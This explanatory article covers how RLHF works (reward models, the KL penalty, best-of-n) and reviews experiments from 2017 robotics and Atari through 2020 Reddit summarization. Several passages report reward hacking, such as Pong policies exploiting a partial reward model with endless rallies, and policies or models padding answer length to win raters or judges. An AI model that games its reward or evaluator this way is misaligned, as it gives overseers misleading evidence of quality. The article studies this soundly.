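# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: where it works, and how well its experiments test it

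## How reinforcement learning from human feedback works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine-learning model to produce outputs that people prefer. People compare pairs of outputs and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the first model is then trained to produce outputs that the second scores highly. Researchers developed the method on simulated robots and video games and later used it to build chat assistants. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the method's roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as machine learning.

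### The missing reward

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behavior to increase its total reward. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward, but most things people want done have no such score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. Its reward would have to be a function of its sensor readings, and nobody knows how to write that function. A rough version tends to produce behavior that earns the reward without doing what people wanted. Writing a formula for a good answer to a question is at least as hard.

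Demonstrations are one way around the difficulty, but they require somebody who can perform the task, which is awkward if the robot has many joints and a body nothing like a human one. People can often recognize success even when they can't define it or produce it themselves. In principle, a person could watch every attempt and assign the reward, but these systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, so this would take too much human time. Christiano and colleagues therefore fitted a model to a modest number of human judgments and used that model to supply the reward everywhere else. This substitution greatly reduces the human time RLHF needs, but it also causes many of RLHF's problems, because the system is trained toward a prediction of what people would choose, and that prediction can be wrong.

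For language models, the policy is the model being trained. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability to every possible answer y. It starts as a pretrained model, which has learned to continue text from the internet and has no particular tendency to be useful.

### Demonstrations, then comparisons

Training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people write example answers and the model learns to imitate them. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes weaknesses of imitation. The training objective treats an invented fact and a harmless choice of synonym as the same kind of error, and it rewards the model for reproducing all the examples, including bad ones. Good examples are also expensive. Lambert observes that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

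In the next stage, the fine-tuned model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a rater marks the best one. Each recorded judgment is a label. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons instead of numerical scores because people found comparisons easier to give in some tasks, and they were just as useful for learning what people wanted.

A rater can also produce many labels at once by ranking several answers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked raters to rank between four and nine answers to a prompt, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs. Those pairs are far from independent, so the number of comparisons overstates how much information a dataset holds. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs together as if they were separate observations, the reward model overfit in a single pass through the data,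 fitting those particular examples at the expense of new ones. They solved this by processing all the pairs from each prompt together.

A label records only which of two answers a rater preferred, and both may be wrong. The source of the answers also matters because models write differently. Lambert reports that developers try to collect labels on answers from the model they are training or a closely related one. For that reason, many projects repeat the process several times, each time collecting new comparisons of the latest policy's answers, training a new reward model, and then training the policy further.

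### Fitting the reward model

The reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with its last layer replaced, so that it reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r(x, y), instead of more text. Raters supplied choices and no numbers, so something has to connect the two. That connection is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

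Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues point out that Elo ratings in chess work the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

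Training adjusts the reward model until the choices that raters actually made become as probable as possible. For each label the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

loss = −log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer))

averaged over all the labels. Suppose the model scores A one point above B. If the rater chose A, the loss is 0.31. If the rater chose B, it is 1.31. A model with no opinion, scoring the two equally, pays 0.69 either way. Now suppose that many raters judge the same pair and 73% of them choose A. The average loss is then lowest when the gap is almost exactly 1, so the size of a gap has a meaning: it is the logarithm of the odds that a rater picks one answer over the other.

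Only the differences between scores affect which choices they predict, so scores of 5 and 4 predict the same choices as scores of 105 and 104. Developers set the zero point by convention, for example by shifting all scores so that human-written answers average 0. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, note that this arbitrary shift can differ from one prompt to the next. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt therefore can't be used to rank answers to different prompts.

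The Bradley–Terry model makes strong assumptions about how people compare answers. It gives each answer a single score, so it cannot represent raters who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It also cannot distinguish disagreement from indifference. If half the raters strongly favor A and the other half strongly favor B, the best-fitting difference in scores is 0, the same as if nobody could tell the two answers apart. The model also implies that raters almost never err when the difference in scores is large. Christiano and colleagues thought that people make mistakes at some constant rate, so they built in a 10% chance that the rater had answered at random.

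### Optimizing the policy

Once the reward model is trained, the last stage is ordinary reinforcement learning. The policy generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Early work on language models used proximal policy optimization (PPO). This stage needs no human raters, so it can use as many prompts and answers as the computing budget allows.

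If the score were all that counted, the policy would drift toward whatever the reward model happens to overrate. The standard objective therefore charges for drift:

maximize: average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

In this expression, π is the policy in training and π₀ is a frozen copy of the starting policy, normally the fine-tuned model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over answers generated by π. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as π favors answers to which π₀ gave low probability. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat, and β sets the penalty per nat.

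Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for penalizing the policy when it drifts from the starting model. The penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer. It also keeps the policy's output similar to the text the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most likely to be right. Optimizing too hard for the reward model's score can raise that score while the real quality falls, which researchers call overoptimization.

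The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form. It is the starting policy, reweighted:

q(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms of the formula for q and rearranging gives r = β log(q/π₀) + β log Z. Substituting this for r in the objective cancels the terms in π₀ and leaves β log Z − β KL(π ‖ q). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is zero if π equals q and negative otherwise, so q is the one best policy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) takes this as the natural way to understand the whole procedure, with the starting policy as a prior belief, the reward as evidence, and q as the updated belief. The arbitrary zero in the scores does not affect q, because adding a constant to every score for a prompt multiplies every weight and Z by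 the same factor, which cancels.

To see how the formula works, suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C, with starting probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1 the weights are 0.5 × 1 = 0.50, 0.3 × 2.718 = 0.82 and 0.2 × 7.389 = 1.48. Dividing each by their sum, 2.79, gives new probabilities of about 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. The average reward rises from 0.70 to 1.35, and the KL divergence is about 0.32 nats. Other values of β give a different balance between reward and KL divergence.

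| β | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 2) | Average reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| starting policy | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 1.03 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 1.76 | 0.92 |
| close to 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.61 |

At β = 1, a policy that always gave answer C would earn the full reward of 2 but incur a penalty of 1.61, for a net of 0.39. That is less than the starting policy's 0.70 and the optimum's 1.03. As β approaches zero, the penalty disappears and all the probability moves to the highest-scoring answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) specifies that this includes only answers the starting policy could already give. An answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward. Language models rarely give any text zero probability,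 but the starting probabilities still matter a great deal, and in this sense RLHF mostly selects among things the model could already do. For example, an answer that starts a billion times less likely than another needs a score about 21β higher to become equally likely.

In practice nobody computes q directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that even estimating Z(x) takes a lot of computation. PPO approaches the optimum by trial and adjustment, but a given run is not guaranteed to reach it. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy, which let them train a policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Their method is known as DPO.

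The reward in the objective does not have to come from people. Verifiable rewards, for example, come from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program passes its tests. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) describes training on preferences and training on such checks as the same optimization problem with a different source for the reward r.

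### Best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling uses a reward model without training the policy. It draws n answers from the starting policy, scores each of them, and keeps the one with the highest score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes it and reinforcement learning as the two usual ways to optimize against a reward model. Best-of-n sampling requires more computation in use, because the policy must generate n answers to every question. Developers can do the extra computation during training instead, by teaching a model to imitate the highest-scoring answers, as Meta did with its Llama 2 models.

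An answer wins if it is drawn at least once and none of the n draws scores higher. With n = 3 in the example above, A wins only if all three draws are A, which has probability 0.5³ = 0.125. The chance that all three draws are A or B is 0.8³ = 0.512, so B wins with probability 0.512 − 0.125 = 0.387. That leaves 0.488 for C. The average reward is 1.36 and the KL divergence is 0.36 nats, very near the result of optimizing with β = 1.

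Many papers compare methods by plotting quality against KL divergence, and for best-of-n they calculate the divergence with the formula log n − (n − 1)/n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this formula gives only an upper bound. For n = 3 it gives 0.43 nats, against the true 0.36. With two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, but the formula's value grows without limit as n increases, so the error does too. The formula is accurate when every answer is so improbable that the n draws are unlikely to include a repeat. Long free-form answers often meet that condition, but short answers, or prompts with an obvious reply, may not.

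Beirami and colleagues also showed that best-of-n can beat a single answer from the starting policy at most n/(n + 1) of the time. The n candidates and the single answer are n + 1 draws from the same policy, so each is equally likely to be the best, and the single answer wins once in n + 1 times. With four candidates, best-of-n can therefore win at most 80% of comparisons. This calculation compares answers by their reward model scores, and human raters may well rank them differently.

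### How researchers test the result

The most direct test of the trained model is its win rate, the share of comparisons in which human raters prefer its answer to one from a fixed baseline. In a well-run test, the raters are not told which model wrote which answer. The win rate depends on the particular raters, prompts and instructions. It also rises when the baseline is weaker, so win rates against different baselines are not comparable. Ouyang and colleagues chose as their baseline a fine-tuned model that fell near the middle of the models they were testing. They acknowledged that their raters had not written the prompts and might misread what the user wanted. Win rates also vary by chance. With 400 independent comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way.

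Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so many papers instead report a win rate judged by a model. A second language model, the LLM judge, reads the prompt and both answers and picks one. The win rate then measures how well a policy's answers match the judge's preferences. How well it reflects human preferences depends on how often the judge and people pick the same answer. Checking this requires human labels, ideally on answers from the same models. If the judge favors long answers, for example, a policy can raise its win rate just by writing more.

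Reward-model accuracy measures an earlier stage of the process. Researchers set aside some human comparisons during training and count how often the reward model gives the higher score to the answer the rater chose. Guessing would be right half the time, and perfect accuracy isn't possible because raters disagree with one another. Ouyang and colleagues found that two raters from the group that supplied the training data agreed 72.6% of the time. Their reward models were 72.4% accurate at predicting the choices of raters whose comparisons were used to train them, and 69.6% accurate for raters whose comparisons were not.

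A reward model can predict raters' choices more often than raters agree with each other, so the first two of those figures don't show that the model has reached the highest possible accuracy. Suppose that every pair of answers split the raters 84 to 16. Two raters picked at random would agree about 73% of the time, but a model that always chose the majority's preferred answer would match a given rater's choice 84% of the time on average. A reward model at 72% could therefore still have considerable room to improve.

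A reward model's accuracy is also a limited guide to the finished policy because researchers usually measure it on answers written before optimization, which changes the answers the policy writes. A reward model may rank ordinary answers well but still give high scores to a few strange ones. These are rare in the test set but can become common as training rewards the policy for writing them.

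## Simulated robots and Atari games trained by comparison, 2017

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used comparisons to train policies for eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. Each task had a built-in reward, but they hid it, so the policies could learn the goal only from choices between short video clips. They then taught three behaviors for which nobody had written a reward, including a backflip. This was the first strong case for RLHF as a general method, because one procedure worked on very different tasks and needed at most a few hours of human time per task.

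### The argument and its forerunners

Christiano and colleagues wanted to teach systems goals that people can recognize but can neither specify nor demonstrate, such as a backflip by a one-legged robot. They also wanted the method to work with feedback from non-experts, scale to large problems and take little of people's time. They used a learned reward model to reduce the time people had to spend.

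Most components of the 2017 method already existed. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes TAMER, a framework Knox and Stone introduced in 2009. In TAMER, a trainer watches a program act and marks its actions as good, neutral or bad. A model learns to predict the marks, and the program chooses the action with the highest predicted mark. Knox and Stone worked on tasks simple enough for a program to learn quickly.

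Akrour and colleagues, in 2012 and 2014, asked people to compare whole attempts at a task, but they worked on small problems and assumed the reward was a weighted sum of hand-chosen features. Wilson and colleagues (2012) used short clips, as Christiano's group later did, but generated the preferences with their own statistical model instead of asking people. The main advance in 2017 was scale. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group with less than ten times as much human time, because short clips take little time to judge.

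### The experiment

The policies had no pretrained model to start from, so they began by acting at random, and there was no KL penalty for moving away from a starting model. Each policy trained on the reward model's scores while raters compared clips of its behavior and the software kept refitting the reward model to the growing set of labels.

The reward model scored each moment of behavior separately, and a clip's score in the Bradley–Terry formula was the sum of its moments' scores. Raters judged whole clips, and fitting the model to those judgments divided the credit among the moments. On the robotics tasks, using single frames instead of clips would have required far more comparisons to reach the same result. It would also have saved little time per comparison, because raters needed a while to understand what they were looking at however short the clip was.

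Christiano and colleagues removed other clues about the goal. In some robotics tasks, the episode normally ends when the robot falls over, which is a clue to the policy that falling matters. The researchers removed these early endings and blacked out the score on the Atari screen.

Contractors did most of the labeling. They received a one- or two-sentence description of each task and, for Atari, instructions to play the game for five minutes first. The clips lasted one to two seconds, and the average comparison took three to five seconds. Raters could also call a tie or say they couldn't tell. As baselines, the researchers trained some policies with a simulated rater, a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. They trained others directly on the true reward by ordinary reinforcement learning.

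On the robotics tasks, policies trained with 700 human labels per task did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. A human label was between half as useful and just as useful as a simulated one, depending on the task. With 1,400 simulated labels, the policies did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. The researchers think the learned reward was easier to learn from because it gave credit for behavior that usually leads to success. Something similar happened with Ant, a four-legged robot, where human labels beat simulated ones, apparently because the instructions told raters to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

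The Atari games were harder, and human raters supplied 5,500 labels for each game. On most games, these labels worked as well as or slightly worse than the same number of simulated labels, and often about as well as 3,300 simulated ones. In the racing game Enduro, the human labels led to a better policy than the true reward did. The game rewards a player for passing other cars, which a policy acting at random rarely does, but the raters gave credit for any progress toward passing.

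Raters saw only about 0.55% of an Atari training run. They compared 5,500 pairs of 25-timestep clips, which add up to 275,000 timesteps out of 50 million. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36, for five hours of work at the US minimum wage, and that a day's computing cost about $25. They concluded that further savings in labels would bring diminishing returns, because labor already cost about as much as computing.

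The new behaviors needed even less feedback than the games. A one-legged robot called Hopper learned to do backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. A two-legged robot, Half-Cheetah, used 800 comparisons to learn to move forward on one leg. In Enduro, a policy learned from about 1,300 comparisons to stay level with other cars instead of passing them, although changes in the background disrupted this.

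### Failures on Breakout, Qbert and Pong

In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks, policies trained on simulated labels reached a score of about 20, or 50 with enough labels. They never matched ordinary reinforcement learning. Human error can't explain the gap, since the simulated rater made no mistakes.

The method failed in a different way on Qbert, a game in which a character hops around a pyramid changing the color of its blocks. With simulated labels, the policy eventually did nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning, but with human labels it never got past the first level. The researchers suspected that short clips of the game were confusing to judge. The argument for RLHF depends on people being able to recognize good behavior, and if the researchers were right, people could not easily do so here, at least from a second or two of play.

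The most instructive failure came when Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the start of training. The results were poor and sometimes bizarre. In Pong, a simple tennis game, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The reward model had learned only part of the true reward from clips of early, clumsy play. As the policy improved, it reached situations that those clips did not cover, and it pursued the part of the goal that the reward model had captured. This is an early example of overoptimization. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the policy learns. They used simulated labels and averaged the results over five runs for the robots and three for the games. Because the simulated labels were always correct, the experiment shows that accurate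 labels can still produce a bad reward model if they cover the wrong behavior.

### What the setup could test

Hiding a known reward let the researchers score every policy exactly, without relying on human judgment, but only on tasks that already had a reward function and so did not need RLHF. The contractors' instructions largely put that hidden reward into words. For Half-Cheetah, they were to prefer the robot that moved to the right as fast as possible, and for Pong, to reward knocking the ball past the opponent. The experiment therefore tested whether a policy could learn a simple, agreed goal from human labels, but it could not test what happens when raters disagree about the goal or have to work it out themselves.

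The true reward can also be a poor measure of what people want. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a study in which five volunteers compared clips of robot behavior, with the true total reward shown above each clip. In pairs like the one the paper illustrates, most of the volunteers chose the clip with the lower total, because high-scoring movement can look clumsy or indirect. A policy that followed such choices would score lower on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues had met a version of this problem and removed the penalty for large joint forces from the standard robotics rewards, because raters can't see those forces.

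The results with human labels are much less certain than those with simulated labels. Each learning curve from human labels comes from a single run, while the curves from simulated labels average five runs for robots and three for games. The researchers noted that training on a learned reward was less stable than training on the true one, so a single run could easily be unrepresentative. On Hopper, progress was irregular because one contractor did not follow the usual labeling schedule.

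A user study in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates how much human runs can vary. Expert users spent 21 minutes giving feedback with each of two interfaces, one for comparing pairs and one for comparing groups. The average reward was 1,043 with groups and 648 with pairs, but comparing groups produced the better policy in only seven of ten sessions, so a researcher who ran a single session could well have drawn the wrong conclusion. For the same reason, the 2017 experiment is good evidence that human labels can work, but weak evidence about how they compare with simulated labels on any one task.

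For lack of time, one of the researchers labeled the clips for Half-Cheetah and for Reacher, a robot arm that has to touch a target. The researchers also gave all the feedback for the new behaviors. They knew how the algorithm worked and what they wanted to see, so their success with the backflip does not show that an untrained person could have taught it. The evidence that the new behaviors succeeded is limited to videos and the researchers' own descriptions, with no success rate or independent judgments. The videos do show that the robot could do a backflip, which is hard to mistake for something else. The method was meant for teaching new behaviors like these, but how reliably it would produce others remained unknown.

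### Raters who make mistakes

Later researchers made the simulated raters less perfect. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark around simulated raters with specific faults. Their general formula is

P(clip A preferred to clip B) = σ(β × (R(A) − R(B)))

where R is the total true reward in a clip and β sets how consistent the rater is. At β = 0 the choices are random, and as β grows the rater approaches the perfect one of 2017. A short-sighted rater gives less weight to earlier moments, multiplying the reward by 0.9 for each step back from the end of the clip, so that something ten steps earlier counts for about a third as much. Other raters declare ties between similar clips, skip pairs in which neither clip shows anything useful, or choose the wrong clip 10% of the time.

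Lee and colleagues tested an updated version of the 2017 method and a newer one, PEBBLE, on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs of each. Both methods did fairly well as long as the labels were correct. Ties and skipped pairs improved results on the harder walking task. But both methods often did poorly when the rater could choose the wrong clip, because of either the 10% error rate or inconsistency at β = 1. The 2017 experiments with a perfect rater therefore made the problem look easier than it was.

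B-Pref flips labels at random, but people who misread a game probably repeat the same mistake, and the reward model then learns something false. Lee and colleagues acknowledged that their simulated raters, each with one fault, might not match real people. Simulated raters have remained common. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) tested a way of choosing which pairs to label on the task of balancing a pole on a cart. They computed the preferences from the built-in reward, which they listed as a limitation. Christiano and colleagues had included a similar task in 2017 as an example of the simpler problems in earlier work. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) also uses scripted raters, with errors adapted from B-Pref.

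### Labels from a crowd

In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) addressed the shortage of human data by hiring about 100 people with no background in reinforcement learning or robotics to label robot movement, mazes, driving and Atari games. Each worker saw five examples that the researchers had labeled and explained. The researchers also mixed in pairs they had already labeled, and discarded labels that fell below a set accuracy. In a trial on a driving task, the examples and the filter together brought agreement with the experts to 98%. The filter makes the labels cleaner, but it treats workers who sincerely disagree with the researchers the same as careless ones.

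The Atari experiments used 2,000 comparisons per game, and each result is an average over three runs. The scores below are for policies trained on the true reward, on simulated labels and on the crowd's labels.

| Game | True reward | Simulated rater | Crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 78.2 | 62.4 | 64.5 |
| Breakout | 79.9 | 3.0 | 33.5 |
| Enduro | 196.9 | 189.5 | 191.5 |
| Pong | 14.5 | 18.5 | 18.6 |
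| Qbert | 11,013 | 8,171 | 11,302 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the crowd's labels consistently beat the simulated ones, but in Boxing, Enduro and Pong the difference is smaller than the variation between runs. Breakout and Qbert were the two games that had gone badly in 2017. This time, the crowd's labels matched the true reward on Qbert. On Breakout they did far better than the simulated labels, but less than half as well as the true reward. The crowd may have beaten the simulated labels on Breakout because many short clips of the game contain no points. A simulated rater has to call a pair of these clips a tie, but a person can see which paddle is better placed to meet the ball.

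These results do not simply overturn the failures of 2017, because Yuan and colleagues trained their policies offline, from a fixed set of recorded behavior and without any practice. An offline policy does not have to discover good play, and researchers do not have to keep labeling new behavior as the policy improves. That continued labeling had proved very important in Pong.

Another weakness of offline tests is that a policy can sometimes do well from the recordings alone, without a useful reward. On the robot and maze tasks, Yuan and colleagues used a collection of recordings called D4RL. With the most consistent of their three training algorithms and the simplest reward model, the crowd's labels gave an average score of 73 on nine walking and running datasets, against 74 for simulated labels and 82 for the true reward, on a scale where random behavior scores 0 and an expert 100. However,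 *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) reports that many offline algorithms do surprisingly well on D4RL even when every reward is zero or the same constant. An earlier version of that study, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021), found that this happens when the recordings come only from experts, whom the policy can imitate. With random or mixed recordings, removing the reward seriously hurt performance. A policy that scores nearly as well on D4RL as one trained on the true reward may therefore owe its success to the recordings, and the main results in *Uni-RLHF* include no policy trained without a reward to rule this out. This objection applies less to the Breakout result, since changing only the source of the labels raised the score from 3 to 33.5.

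### People judging images and real robots

Tasks without a built-in reward test RLHF better, because they are what it is for. In *HERO*, Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues (2024) used live human feedback to adjust Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. A person sorted each batch of images into good and bad and picked the best one, and the software rewarded new images for resembling it. After 1,152 such judgments, the share of normal-looking hands rose from 11.9% to 34.2%, about what an earlier method had achieved with 5,000. On four other prompts, success rates reached 75% or more after 512 judgments. For one blue rose in a vase, the rate rose from 35% to 81%.

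Three people gave the feedback on those four prompts, each for a separate training run, and each then judged the results of their own run. This is a reasonable test of whether the model learned what that person wanted, but not of whether anyone else would agree. For a view of mountains from a train window, rewriting the prompt had already raised success from 41% to 94%, so the feedback had little left to improve.

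*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) challenges the 2017 results more directly because it used a physical robot. It trained a robot arm to set a table, put toast on a plate, fold shorts and place a cube in a chosen bowl. When people judged which of two attempts was better overall, as Christiano and colleagues had asked them to do with clips, the average success rate was 33%. Several times as many comparisons raised it only to 34%. Without preferences, imitating the example recordings reached 31%, and adding the robot's own successful attempts to those recordings raised this to 37%.

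Torne and colleagues' method collected separate judgments on qualities such as speed, smoothness and hygiene, and it succeeded 75% of the time. In the toast task, one overall choice can be hard to make because one attempt might pick up the toast with the robot's fingers, which is unhygienic, while another might use the spatula but drop the toast. Success rates on this task were 0% and 10% with overall comparisons and 70% with separate judgments. Each rate comes from only 20 trials, but the difference is too large to be explained by chance.

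Torne and colleagues changed the 2017 method, so the low scores for overall comparisons do not mean that the original fails on real robots. Their raters watched whole attempts instead of clips of a second or two, and their policies learned mostly from recorded attempts. They considered the kind of reinforcement learning used in simulation too demanding for a physical robot, which made between 128 and 400 attempts per task in their experiments. Christiano and colleagues had relied on practice being far easier to obtain than human judgment. This is true for a video game, where a policy can practice for 50 million timesteps in about a day, but practice is also hard to obtain on a real robot.

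## Summaries of Reddit posts, 2020

A language model, like a program that plays video games, needs only computing time to make another attempt. But writing has no true score, so people have to judge it. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarize Reddit posts and asked raters to compare the results with summaries that people had written. The experiment is good early evidence that training on people's comparisons can make a model's summaries better than the human examples it first learned to imitate.

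### Raters who rewarded copying

A year earlier, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had tried the same thing with GPT-2, an older and smaller OpenAI model. For simple changes of style, such as continuing a story in a cheerful tone, 5,000 comparisons were enough. For summaries, they collected 60,000 labels, each marking the best of four options, and the result looked impressive. A majority of three raters preferred the trained model's summary to the human-written one on 96% of Reddit posts.

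The researchers found this worrying because the model was mostly copying. It copied whole sentences from Reddit posts 71% of the time and from news articles 98% of the time. Raters slightly preferred the even cruder method of using the post's first three sentences, which beat the trained model's summary 55% to 45%.

One advantage of copying is that copied sentences are usually true. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model and found that 26 of the copying model's were accurate, compared with 8 from a model trained by imitation. The instructions told raters to penalize information that wasn't in the post, but didn't tell them to penalize copying. This can't fully explain why raters preferred copying, because they also preferred copied text to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that many raters only checked for copying, which is quick. Two of the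 researchers, choosing the best of four summaries, agreed only about 60% of the time, so a 96% vote for the copying model on such a subjective task also suggests that the raters shared some simple rule.

The researchers had collected labels continuously during training, so by the time they identified a poor rater, the reward model might already have learned from that person's labels. They planned to collect labels in batches next time, and the team did so in 2020.

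The team also changed how it worked with raters. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that the earlier raters had often given high marks to summaries the researchers thought were average. This time the researchers hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour, which removed the reason to hurry. They trained the contractors, answered questions in a shared chat room, held individual video calls, and kept checking how often the contractors' choices matched their own.

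### Better than the examples

Reddit users often end a long post with a short summary marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). These summaries were the examples for supervised fine-tuning and the reference in the tests. Raters supplied 64,832 comparisons, about 12 times as many as Christiano and colleagues used for each Atari game. Reading a post and two summaries also takes much longer than watching two short clips, and the work took thousands of hours.

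Raters preferred the summaries of an RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to the reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model about ten times larger. For an RLHF model with 6.7 billion parameters, the figure was about 70%. Raters also scored summaries from 1 to 7. They gave an overall score of 7 to 45% of the larger RLHF model's summaries, 23% of the reference summaries and 20% of the summaries from a supervised model of the same size. The larger RLHF model still wrote some inaccurate summaries.

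A model that imitated the posters perfectly would win half its comparisons against their summaries, and the large supervised model was already close to that. Training on raters' choices isn't tied to the quality of the posters' summaries. A rater can pick the better of two summaries even when both are better than the poster's, and the reward model can learn from that choice.

The posters' summaries were easy to beat, however. The posters wrote them quickly and without pay, and OpenAI acknowledged that people could write better ones. A fairer test of imitation would have been to spend the same money on careful summaries by trained writers and fine-tune a model on those. Stiennon and colleagues left this out because of the cost. Their results show that training on comparisons works better than imitating existing summaries, but not whether it works better than imitating good summaries that cost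 the same to collect.

Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, came closer to answering that question. They fixed the total number of training examples, at sizes from 100 to 20,000, and varied the split between demonstrations and comparisons. For summaries, they used the Reddit posters' own TL;DRs as demonstrations and the comparisons from 2020. Below about 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. Above that, the best mixtures were largely comparisons. Training on 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, worked as well as training on 20,000, three-quarters of them demonstrations. Training on comparisons alone worked poorly, especially for small models.

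Raghavendra and colleagues counted a demonstration and a comparison as equally expensive, which probably favors demonstrations, since writing a summary usually takes longer than choosing between two. But their demonstrations were still the posters' casual summaries, so a test with carefully written ones is still missing. They also trained with DPO rather than reinforcement learning.

### News articles

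Stiennon and colleagues next tested their Reddit-trained models on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, which are more than twice as long as the posts and written in a very different style. The models had seen news during pretraining, but none of the human feedback was on news summaries. The 6.7B RLHF model did nearly as well as a model of the same size fine-tuned on news summaries, although its summaries were about half as long. Among summaries of similar length, raters scored its summaries above the human-written references.

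The model's improvement on news is better evidence than the Reddit win rates that the raters had taught it something general about summarizing. A model that had learned only the habits of Reddit posters, or how to exploit the reward model on Reddit posts, would have been unlikely to improve on news. But the news reference summaries were also a weak standard. In the 2019 tests, raters preferred the first three sentences of an article to its reference summary 89% of the time.

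### Length and word overlap

Raters tended to prefer longer summaries, and the RLHF models learned to write up to the maximum length allowed. Stiennon and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted each choice from which policy had written the summary and how its length compared with the reference's. They estimated that if the lengths had been equal, the preference for the 6.7B model over the references would have fallen from 70% to about 65%. Length explained about a third of the gap between that model and the supervised model of the same size.

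Most of the improvement therefore came from something other than length. Correcting for length may even understate the improvement, because longer summaries can cover more of the post, and the correction removes some of that real merit. It doesn't account for other superficial features that raters might like. Few later tests made even this correction, although LLM judges also tend to favor long answers.

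The team also asked whether the human comparisons were necessary. Researchers had long scored summaries with ROUGE, an automatic measure that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human reference, and this score can also serve as a reward. Stiennon and colleagues applied best-of-n sampling to the supervised model, choosing among its summaries with either ROUGE or the reward model. Choosing by ROUGE stopped improving quality sooner and reached a much lower peak, although very heavy optimization against the reward model eventually made summaries worse too.

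ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. It agreed with the rater's choice on about 57% of pairs from supervised models but only about 50% of pairs from the RLHF model, which is no better than chance. A good summary can use quite different words from the reference, so word overlap is of little help in comparing summaries once the obviously bad ones are gone.

Because OpenAI released the comparisons, other researchers could examine this too. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) trained a reward model on just 2,000 of them, chosen at random, and compared its scores with expert ratings of news summaries. Its scores correlated more closely with the experts' ratings of coherence, accuracy, fluency and relevance than any of three versions of ROUGE. For fluency, the rank correlation was 0.76, against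 0.52 for the best version of ROUGE.

### Rater agreement as a ceiling

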